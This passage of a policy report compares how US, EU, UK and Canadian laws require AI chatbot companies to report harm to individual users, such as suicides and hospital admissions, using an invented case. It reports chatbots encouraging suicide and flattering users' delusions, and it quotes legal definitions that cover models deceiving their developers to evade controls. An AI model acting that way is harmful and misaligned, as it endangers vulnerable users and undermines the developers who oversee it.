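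Enforcement of the reporting duty also looks weak. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, but a late or inaccurate annual report would rarely injure anyone in particular. Prosecutors might be able to act under California's general unfair competition law, but SB 243 assigns no agency to check the numbers.

### Adam's Law

California went further for children with SB 1119, called Adam's Law. It became law on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

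The text reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) comes closest among these laws to imposing a duty to report one person's harm. If an operator knows of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable, unless it has already done so, and keep the relevant conversations in an exportable form for at least three years. It may not delete the account during that time.

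The wording allows two readings. "Based on" may describe how the operator knows of the harm. The duty would then almost never apply to a death, because the child can no longer send messages that would reveal it. Or it may describe why the child came to harm, so the operator would have to judge the cause before notifying anyone. Drug regulators avoid this second problem by asking for reports of events that follow a drug's use, whatever the cause. Under either reading, the company notifies the parent, who usually already knows of a death, and not the state. The duty to preserve the chats is probably more useful to a bereaved family.

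If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child an easy way to connect to a crisis line. The operator can therefore comply by offering the crisis line alone, without telling any adult in the child's life.

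SB 1119 requires operators that allow children to set up a public way for third parties to report incidents to them, which fills one gap that families have run into. A teacher or an aunt could use it, but Dana's sister couldn't rely on it because Dana is 41. By January 2028, the state attorney general must also open a channel for complaints about companion chatbots that isn't limited to children.

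Independent audits of child safety start by January 2029. Companies with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The attorney general gets a summary and can ask for the full report for cause, but it stays confidential. According to the California Legislature, an earlier version would have required the attorney general to publish annual findings and give qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. GovBuddy's summary still mentions the annual report, but the enacted text doesn't contain it.

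Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over violations of some of the safeguards, but not over a missing reporting mechanism or a failure to notify them after a child's serious self-harm.

### Why the frontier laws miss single deaths

"Critical safety incident" might sound as though it covers a teenager's suicide. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, gives the term a much narrower meaning. It covers four kinds of event:

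- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done something on a short list, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, evading control, or acting without meaningful oversight in a way that would be murder or assault if a human did it.

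The deaths of Rottenberg and Raine meet none of these conditions, and neither does Dana's admission to hospital. The Tumbler Ridge attack doesn't appear to qualify either, although the attacker killed eight people. If a faulty update contributed to 60 suicides in a month and counted as a single incident, it would exceed the threshold for deaths. But encouraging suicide isn't on the list of conduct, and California treats it as a separate crime from murder.

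The best argument for including a single death among reportable incidents relies on SB 53's third category, loss of control, where one death can qualify without 50 others. A lawyer could argue that a developer has lost control of a model that encourages suicide against its training. This seems a stretch, because SB 53 is about models that escape human direction, and a flattering reply to a lonely user is an ordinary product failure.

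Under California law, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A drug company has the same amount of time to report one patient's serious and unexpected reaction. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, but these are unlikely to cover the kinds of harm to users described here.

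New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but it doesn't require them to report a death that falls outside its definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to bring its definitions close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

This division between catastrophes and ordinary harms also suits some companies. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, describes Google's proposal to create a new regulator for the most serious national security and public safety risks and leave more familiar harms largely to existing law. There is a reasonable case for treating a biological weapon differently from a harmful conversation, but existing law has no system for reporting such conversations, so they would go uncounted.

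### Other states and the fight over exemptions

New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine also passed chatbot laws in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) describes the first generation of these laws as mainly about telling users they are talking to an AI and showing them crisis lines. These laws don't appear to require reports of individual harm. By March 2026, the Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states.

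That month Oregon passed SB 1546, which lets individuals sue, and Washington was about to enact HB 2225. According to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, laws like these typically make companies report to state authorities when they refer users to mental health resources. SB 243 uses the same measure. The Future of Privacy Forum lists Washington's HB 2225 and a Utah bill, HB 438, among the few that would require public disclosures about safety protocols or incidents. An Illinois bill, SB 3262, would require an audit every two years and an annual report to the attorney general, according to the Illinois General Assembly text.

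Reporting duties help little if the law exempts the chatbots that people use. Transformer compared six bills that closely resembled Oregon's, in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. Under those five bills, if a teenager typed the same message into a stand-alone companion app and an assistant inside a social network, only the companion app's company would have to count its response. In mid-March, the Georgia and Hawaii bills had passed their senates, Arizona's had passed its house, and Nebraska's looked likely to fail in committee.

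Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported in September that the technology industry had contributed heavily to many state bills, and that some had become law that year with language that exempts most of the popular chatbots. NPR adds that consumer advocates consider California's SB 243, the model for many of these bills, friendly to industry.

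Companies are entitled to comment on bills, and lawmakers often need their technical help. Similar wording in six states doesn't prove that Google wrote it. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he hadn't seen a model bill and that Google had simply made consistent requests. But the exemptions are hard to defend on their merits. Putting a chatbot inside a larger app doesn't make it safer for a user in crisis, and a larger app may reach more children.

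A model bill from EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, would require companies to publish "key user safety metrics" for their chatbots. It would also bar them from giving the police access to chats without a proper warrant. These provisions are compatible because aggregate metrics don't reveal anyone's messages, but the warrant requirement might prevent voluntary referrals like those OpenAI makes when it believes a user is about to kill someone.

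### Federal orders and bills

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. Torney (2025) cited the inquiry in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee a few days later. The FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, under a power that lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked how the companies measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after release.

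The FTC could use these orders to obtain evidence that the state laws don't cover, such as a lab's internal estimates. But the orders are a one-time request that creates no continuing duty to report cases, and they focus on young people. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any results by December 2026. That isn't unusual. It ordered social media companies to provide information in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024.

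In December 2025, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies to ask for something closer to incident reporting. They called AI "a danger to the public", according to Bonifield in *State AGs warn Google, Meta, and OpenAI that their chatbots could be breaking the law*. They wanted companies to handle mental health incidents as they handle security breaches, with published procedures, and to notify users whom a chatbot had exposed to harmful sycophantic or delusional replies. Notifying users would be an advance, because someone like Allan Brooks might learn from the company itself that his supposed discovery was false.

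The attorneys general set a deadline of 16 January 2026 for a response to their letter. The letter can't create a duty to report, but the attorneys general who signed it can sue. Kentucky has already sued Character.AI's parent company.

Congress has passed no law that requires labs to report when users are harmed. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would keep AI companions away from minors, and the SAFE Bots Act, a House bill, would set rules for chatbots that talk to minors. The SAFE Bots Act became part of a larger children's package, the KIDS Act. As introduced, neither bill would require a lab to tell a federal agency that a user had been injured. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

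Federal politicians have also tried to limit state AI laws. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on these laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and that another Republican attempt failed in December. President Trump then signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state laws. Federal regulators may withhold some funding from states that keep the laws it challenges, according to the ABA Journal. The White House has been more sympathetic to rules for children. Its March 2026 framework endorsed protections against sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*.

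### Objections to mandatory reports

The most serious legal objection is that a duty to report may force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that the law compelled speech based on its content. Such a law survives only if the state can show that it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

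The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary thought the counts in the original version of SB 243 might interfere with a company's editorial judgement, though it accepted that they served an important public health goal and contained no transcripts. The Future of Privacy Forum notes the same concern about bills that require reports on what users say about suicide.

Bommasani and colleagues answer that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome to provide. By that standard, a report that a user was admitted to hospital on 14 March is easier to defend than a count of suicidal thoughts, which requires a definition. The disclosures that SB 243 kept, descriptions of a company's protocols, most resemble the moderation policies in *X Corp.* A duty to report deaths and hospital admissions might therefore be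 easier to defend than the duty California passed, provided that the company didn't also have to say whether its chatbot was to blame.

Companies also object to vague definitions. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill's July version, TechNet, which led an industry coalition against the bill, asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview is meeting a user's "social needs". The question is fair, and *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, similarly criticises "nebulous definitions" of harm. But these are arguments for better definitions. Death and hospital admission are clear events to define, and a law could apply to any chatbot with more than a certain number of users, regardless of what needs it meets.

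TechNet added that annual reports and audits would cost a great deal and reduce risk very little. The state's health department said it could collect and publish the SB 243 data with its existing staff. That is believable for one short report per company, but investigating individual cases would cost far more. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost a federal agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably exceed the cost.

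Privacy is a weak objection to reporting totals and a stronger one to reporting individual cases, though replacing names with codes, as drug companies do, would help. Bagchi objects that a company can't verify that a user is a minor without intruding on everyone's privacy. A reporting rule that covered both adults and children would avoid much of that problem.

Fear of lawsuits is probably the main practical obstacle to reporting. Bommasani and colleagues observe that reporting works best when companies and regulators share an interest in finding the problem. Even mandatory systems, they note, can have poor compliance. An airline wants to know why another airline's plane nearly crashed, but a lab gains less from telling the state about a user's death if the report may become evidence against it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest legal protection as an incentive to report, and point to NASA's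 confidential reporting scheme for aviation safety. Such protection need not stop an injured user from suing.

TechNet would prefer that only the attorney general enforce the rules, because private suits could punish a company for a glitch that delays a notice. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, a plaintiff needs a real injury, so a missing notice that harms nobody wouldn't support a claim, which largely answers TechNet's objection. Leaving enforcement to attorneys general is also a problem because they often lack the staff and have to ask for money, Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, told Transformer.

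### What lawsuits bring to light

Most of the detailed public evidence about individual cases has come from lawsuits, the press and the police. A yearly count of crisis notices would not include such details. Juliana Montoya of Colorado began using Character.AI's chatbots at 13 and died by suicide in November 2023. NPR reports that her family learned what the bots had written to her when police analysed her phone. The logs contained sexual conversations that she hadn't started and had at first tried to stop. She later told another chatbot about severe mental health problems, which her mother attributes largely to shame over those conversations.

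Lawsuits can also reveal what a company knew. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the main legal claims in chatbot cases, including defective design, negligence, deceptive marketing and failure to warn. A family claiming that a lab failed to warn users of a known danger has to show that the lab knew about it. The family can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, to ask for test results, internal messages, and records of what the classifiers flagged and who saw it. A court can also find out whether the company followed the protocols that SB 243 requires.

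This matters most for labs that publish little about their users' distress, such as Google. In March 2026 the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide, sued Google, alleging among other things that Gemini had encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google replied that AI models "are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line. The public learned more about one Gemini user from the lawsuit and Google's reply than it would from any report Google has to file under the laws described here.

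Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that court rulings could become de facto safety standards before Congress acts. If a court held that a lab should have acted on 23 high-confidence flags in one boy's account, every lab would have a strong reason to count flags by account, whether or not a statute required it.

Lawsuits, however, are a very poor measure of harm. The Future of Privacy Forum knew of 13 cases in March 2026, and NPR found at least 75 by mid-September. Families had by then filed 37 over the Tumbler Ridge attack alone, so if NPR counted those, about half of its total concerned one attack. Families can sue only if they suspect the chatbot, and lawyers choose cases they think they can win. A man who lost his job and marriage after months of delusions may never find a lawyer, particularly if he was ill before he started using the chatbot.

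Many cases will also end before the public sees the evidence. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle five lawsuits over self-harm and suicide, according to The American Prospect, and Character.AI's settlements in January 2026 included the Montoyas'. A settlement may be the best outcome for a grieving family, but it usually means that the logs and the company's account of them are never tested at trial. TechNet, arguing that only the attorney general should be able to sue, complained that private lawsuits encourage "non-public settlements". That is also a good reason to require companies to report serious harms whether or not anyone sues.

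## Reporting duties in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada

The European Union requires some labs to tell a regulator when even one person is seriously harmed, but only if the lab thinks its product probably played a part. No US state clearly has such a rule. The United Kingdom and Canada don't have one for general chatbots, although Canada's parliament is considering a bill that would cover them.

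An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. Marek is 45, lives in Poland and has no history of mental illness. Every night for five months, he tells a general-purpose chatbot about his theory of gravity, and it replies that he is close to a Nobel Prize. In late January 2027, doctors admit him to hospital with delusions. His wife finds the conversations and, on 1 February, writes to the large lab that developed both the chatbot and the model behind it.

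### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; or
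- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to one person is enough. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples of serious harm to health, including a condition that requires a hospital stay and a psychological disease that keeps somebody from functioning day to day. Marek has both. The examples describe the condition of individual patients, which makes it hard for a lab to argue that one patient is too few, even though a footnote says the assessment should generally consider the scale and scope of the harm. If Marek had lost only his job and his marriage, the definition probably wouldn't cover him.

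Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the product regulator) of the country where it occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the text as amended in July 2026, gives the provider at most 15 days from learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several countries. Within those limits, the provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The first report may be incomplete.

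A US drug company also has 15 days to report, but it doesn't first have to decide what caused the event. Under the Commission's draft, an AI system caused a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the system. Nobody can know whether Marek would have become ill anyway, but it is easier to argue that he would not have had this particular delusion, and been admitted that January, without a chatbot that kept agreeing with him. The lab is the first to judge whether there is a link, however, and if it decides that one is unlikely, it reports nothing and the regulator may never learn about the case.

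Article 73 also protects evidence. After reporting an incident, the provider has to investigate it, and must tell the authorities before the investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft guidance lists software updates and changes to log files as possible alterations. The rule could be very useful with chatbots, because investigators can rerun Marek's conversations only if the lab still has the version he used.

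### When a chatbot is "high-risk"

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, describes two ways for a system to qualify as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

An AI system can count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose or treat illness, so an app sold as a treatment for depression might qualify. A general chatbot isn't a medical device just because lonely people confide in it. Even for medical devices, Article 73 of the Act only requires reports of breaches of fundamental rights,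 because the EU's medical device law already covers injuries. Under that law, manufacturers must report serious incidents to a national regulator within 15 days, or within ten if someone dies or their health seriously and unexpectedly declines.

A system can also qualify through its use. The Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education and biometrics, but not emotional support. Emotion recognition is listed only when the system works from biometric data. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* gives the example of smartwatches that detect feelings while tracking heart rate. A chatbot that responds to Marek's typed messages does not infer emotion from biometric data, though one that judged his mood from his voice might.

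General-purpose systems could still count as high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A chatbot sold as help with any office task, including ranking job applicants, could therefore qualify as an employment tool. Article 73 would then require its provider to report "any serious incident", with no exception for incidents unrelated to recruitment, so the lab might have to report Marek's admission.

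That result would be strange, and labs would surely contest it. The draft on Article 73 excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use, but OpenAI could hardly call emotional attachment unexpected after publishing an estimate of how common it is. A lab would do better to clearly exclude recruitment and the other listed uses in all its materials. Under the current drafts, emotional support alone does not make a general chatbot high-risk.

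No lab has to answer the question yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. In the official version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment doesn't postpone Article 73 by name, but it postpones the rules that make a system high-risk, so Article 73 seems to bind nobody until those rules apply. Even then, a chatbot already on the market is exempt until its design changes significantly, though a new model might well count as such a change.

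The guidance is also late. The Act required it by August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until that September. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have been published.

The amendment also changed who receives the reports. If one company developed both the model and the chatbot, it reports to the Commission's AI Office, which must pass the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the lab's European office is in Dublin, the Irish regulator would hear about Marek, but the amendment does not expressly require anyone to tell the Polish regulator. The AI Office can also order a company to keep documents and data, which could stop a lab from deleting the conversations.

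### The duty on the most capable models

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has separately required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly exceed that threshold. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

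The details of this duty are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover it. Labs can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with Article 55.

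| Harm | Time limit after the lab learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A lab that has signed the Code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The lab should describe the harm, the chain of events, the evidence that its model was involved and its response. Under the Code, labs should also consider looking for incidents in police reports, the news and social media, and making it easier for users and others to report them.

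Harm to one person's mental health qualifies as a serious incident, because the Act refers to "a person's health" and the Code mentions mental health. The Act's definition sets no minimum number of victims, unlike California's definition of a catastrophic risk. A lab could object that the Code is about systemic risks, meaning harm on a large scale, and that one man's delusions are not systemic. But the Act uses systemic risk to decide which models the duty covers.

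The causation test is again the easiest way for a lab to avoid reporting. The lab has until 16 February to report Marek's admission if it thinks a causal link with its model is reasonably likely. The conversations show the chatbot endorsing his delusion for months, so a careful lab would report it. A reluctant lab could argue that Marek was probably already becoming ill, since he was arguing about gravity all night. The AI Office could challenge that argument, but only if it heard about the case from somebody else. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires anyone to publish the incident reports, so the public may never learn how many there are.

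### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires very large services to study the harm they may do across all their users, but it doesn't require a company to report an injury like Marek's. On 31 August 2026, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million.

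OpenAI has until about the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra obligations. Four of them could produce evidence about harm to users:

- At least once a year, OpenAI must assess systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.
- An independent auditor must check its compliance every year.
- It must publish a transparency report every six months, with indicators of how accurate its automated moderation tools are and how often they err.
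- Under Article 40, it must give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks.

The error rates would be especially useful because OpenAI has published none for the classifiers behind its mental health estimates. But OpenAI might be able to leave those classifiers out, because the DSA defines content moderation as dealing with material that is illegal or breaks the company's terms, and Marek's messages about gravity fit neither description.

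Article 40 would let researchers request data from companies by applying to a national regulator, which for OpenAI is presumably Ireland's. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator decides on each request, but the company can ask for changes if the request would endanger its security or trade secrets. Researchers could study how often months of nightly use precede signs of delusion, which nobody outside a lab can now do with a representative sample. They would still need hospital records to find out who became ill.

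Because ChatGPT is classified as a search engine, it is unclear how the rules treat conversations in which it never searches the web. If OpenAI could leave these out of its risk assessments, it would exclude most of the conversations relevant to this report. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list this among the open questions, many of which they expect the Commission's supervision to settle over the coming months.

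The first platforms came under these rules in April 2023 and published their first risk assessments 19 months later, in November 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first assessment would appear around the end of March 2028. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Claude and Character.AI do not appear to have joined it.

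### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. According to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), Ofcom, the regulator, says a chatbot falls under the Act only if it lets users interact with each other, works as a search service or publishes pornography. ChatGPT can search the web, and OpenAI's complaints route for UK users suggests that the company accepts that the Act applies at least in part. A companion app in which each user talks only to the chatbot may be exempt.

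Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* adds that AI-generated content shared on a platform the Act covers is treated like any other user content. If Marek lived in Leeds and posted his chatbot's replies on a social network, the network would have duties over them, but the company behind the chatbot might have none when he read them alone. Where the Act applies, its main duties concern illegal content and the protection of children, and it does not require a company to report that an adult user has been hospitalised.

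The UK government plans to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* describes new powers for ministers to amend the Act through secondary legislation, which is quicker than passing a new act. The stated aim, quoted by Pinsent Masons, is to make chatbots outside the Act "protect their users from illegal content". Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the change might cover a reply that did so. It may not cover legal replies, such as telling a man that he deserves a Nobel Prize. In June and July 2026, the government also announced plans to protect children online. Griffiths (2026), in *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, reminded companies on Ofcom's behalf that these announcements had not changed their existing duties.

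Medical device law is stricter but covers few chatbots, because it applies only to products with a medical purpose. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency within much the same time limits as in the EU. Patients, relatives and doctors can report problems with a device through the agency's Yellow Card scheme, which also takes reports of side effects from medicines. Other chatbots have no similar reporting system.

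Britain has two further procedures, but both apply only after a death, so neither would help Marek, who is alive. A coroner in England or Wales who thinks action could prevent future deaths must write to whoever could take it, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. The letters and replies are normally public. When a child has died, the Online Safety Act also lets Ofcom require companies to provide information for the coroner's investigation.

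### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It covers AI chatbots as well as social media and would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour by their chatbots, and take emergency measures in a crisis. They would also have to publish a digital safety plan explaining how they meet their obligations.

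Canada's Bill C-34 would require AI labs to disclose when they notify the police about users, but it would not require them to notify the police. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) reports that companies would have to disclose their criteria and procedures for notifying the police about users who may harm others. They would also have to state in their plans how often they do so, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. The Government of Canada describes the duty as one of openness about reporting thresholds in a crisis, including when users intend to harm themselves. This could finally make OpenAI and its competitors explain what they do when an adult is a danger only to herself.

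British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but objected that it does not require AI companies to report violent content to the police (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In the EU, the DSA imposes a similar duty on hosting services, which store information for their users. They must tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is debatable whether a chatbot is a hosting service.

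Sharma is right that publishing a threshold does not stop a company from setting it too high. But a duty to report all violent content would send the police large numbers of jokes, fictional scenes and intrusive thoughts. The bill takes a middle course. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* notes that the new regulator could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police. The regulator could also penalize companies that break the law by up to C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

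Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, complains that the government has left dozens of key issues to later regulations. On 5 December 2026, the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. The published summaries of the bill mention no requirement for labs to report a user's death or hospital admission.

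### Marek's case in each system

The table assumes that Marek lives in the country concerned and that his wife writes to the lab on 1 February 2027.

| Rule | Must anyone report his admission? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No. From December 2027, the lab must if its chatbot is high-risk and a causal link is reasonably likely | AI Office | 15 days after the lab learns of it |
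| AI Act, Article 55 and the Code | Yes, the lab must if it thinks a causal link is reasonably likely | AI Office | 16 February 2027 |
| Digital Services Act | No, but a designated service's risk assessment should cover this kind of harm | Commission, and later the public | Yearly |
| Medical device rules, EU and UK | Only the manufacturer, and only if the chatbot is a medical device | National device regulator | 10 or 15 days |
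| Online Safety Act, UK | No | Nobody | No deadline |
| Bill C-34, Canada | No, and it is not yet law | Nobody | No deadline |

All of these duties fall on companies. Marek's psychiatrist knows most about his illness but has no duty under any of these rules to tell the lab or a regulator about the chatbot. The Article 55 deadline therefore depends on his wife's message and on who opens it. OpenAI's support staff answered Allan Brooks with advice on personalisation settings. If the lab's staff answered Marek's wife the same way, the lab might later claim that nobody there understood its model was involved. Under the European drug rule, the time limit starts even if no employee has read the message, but the AI Act has no equivalent.
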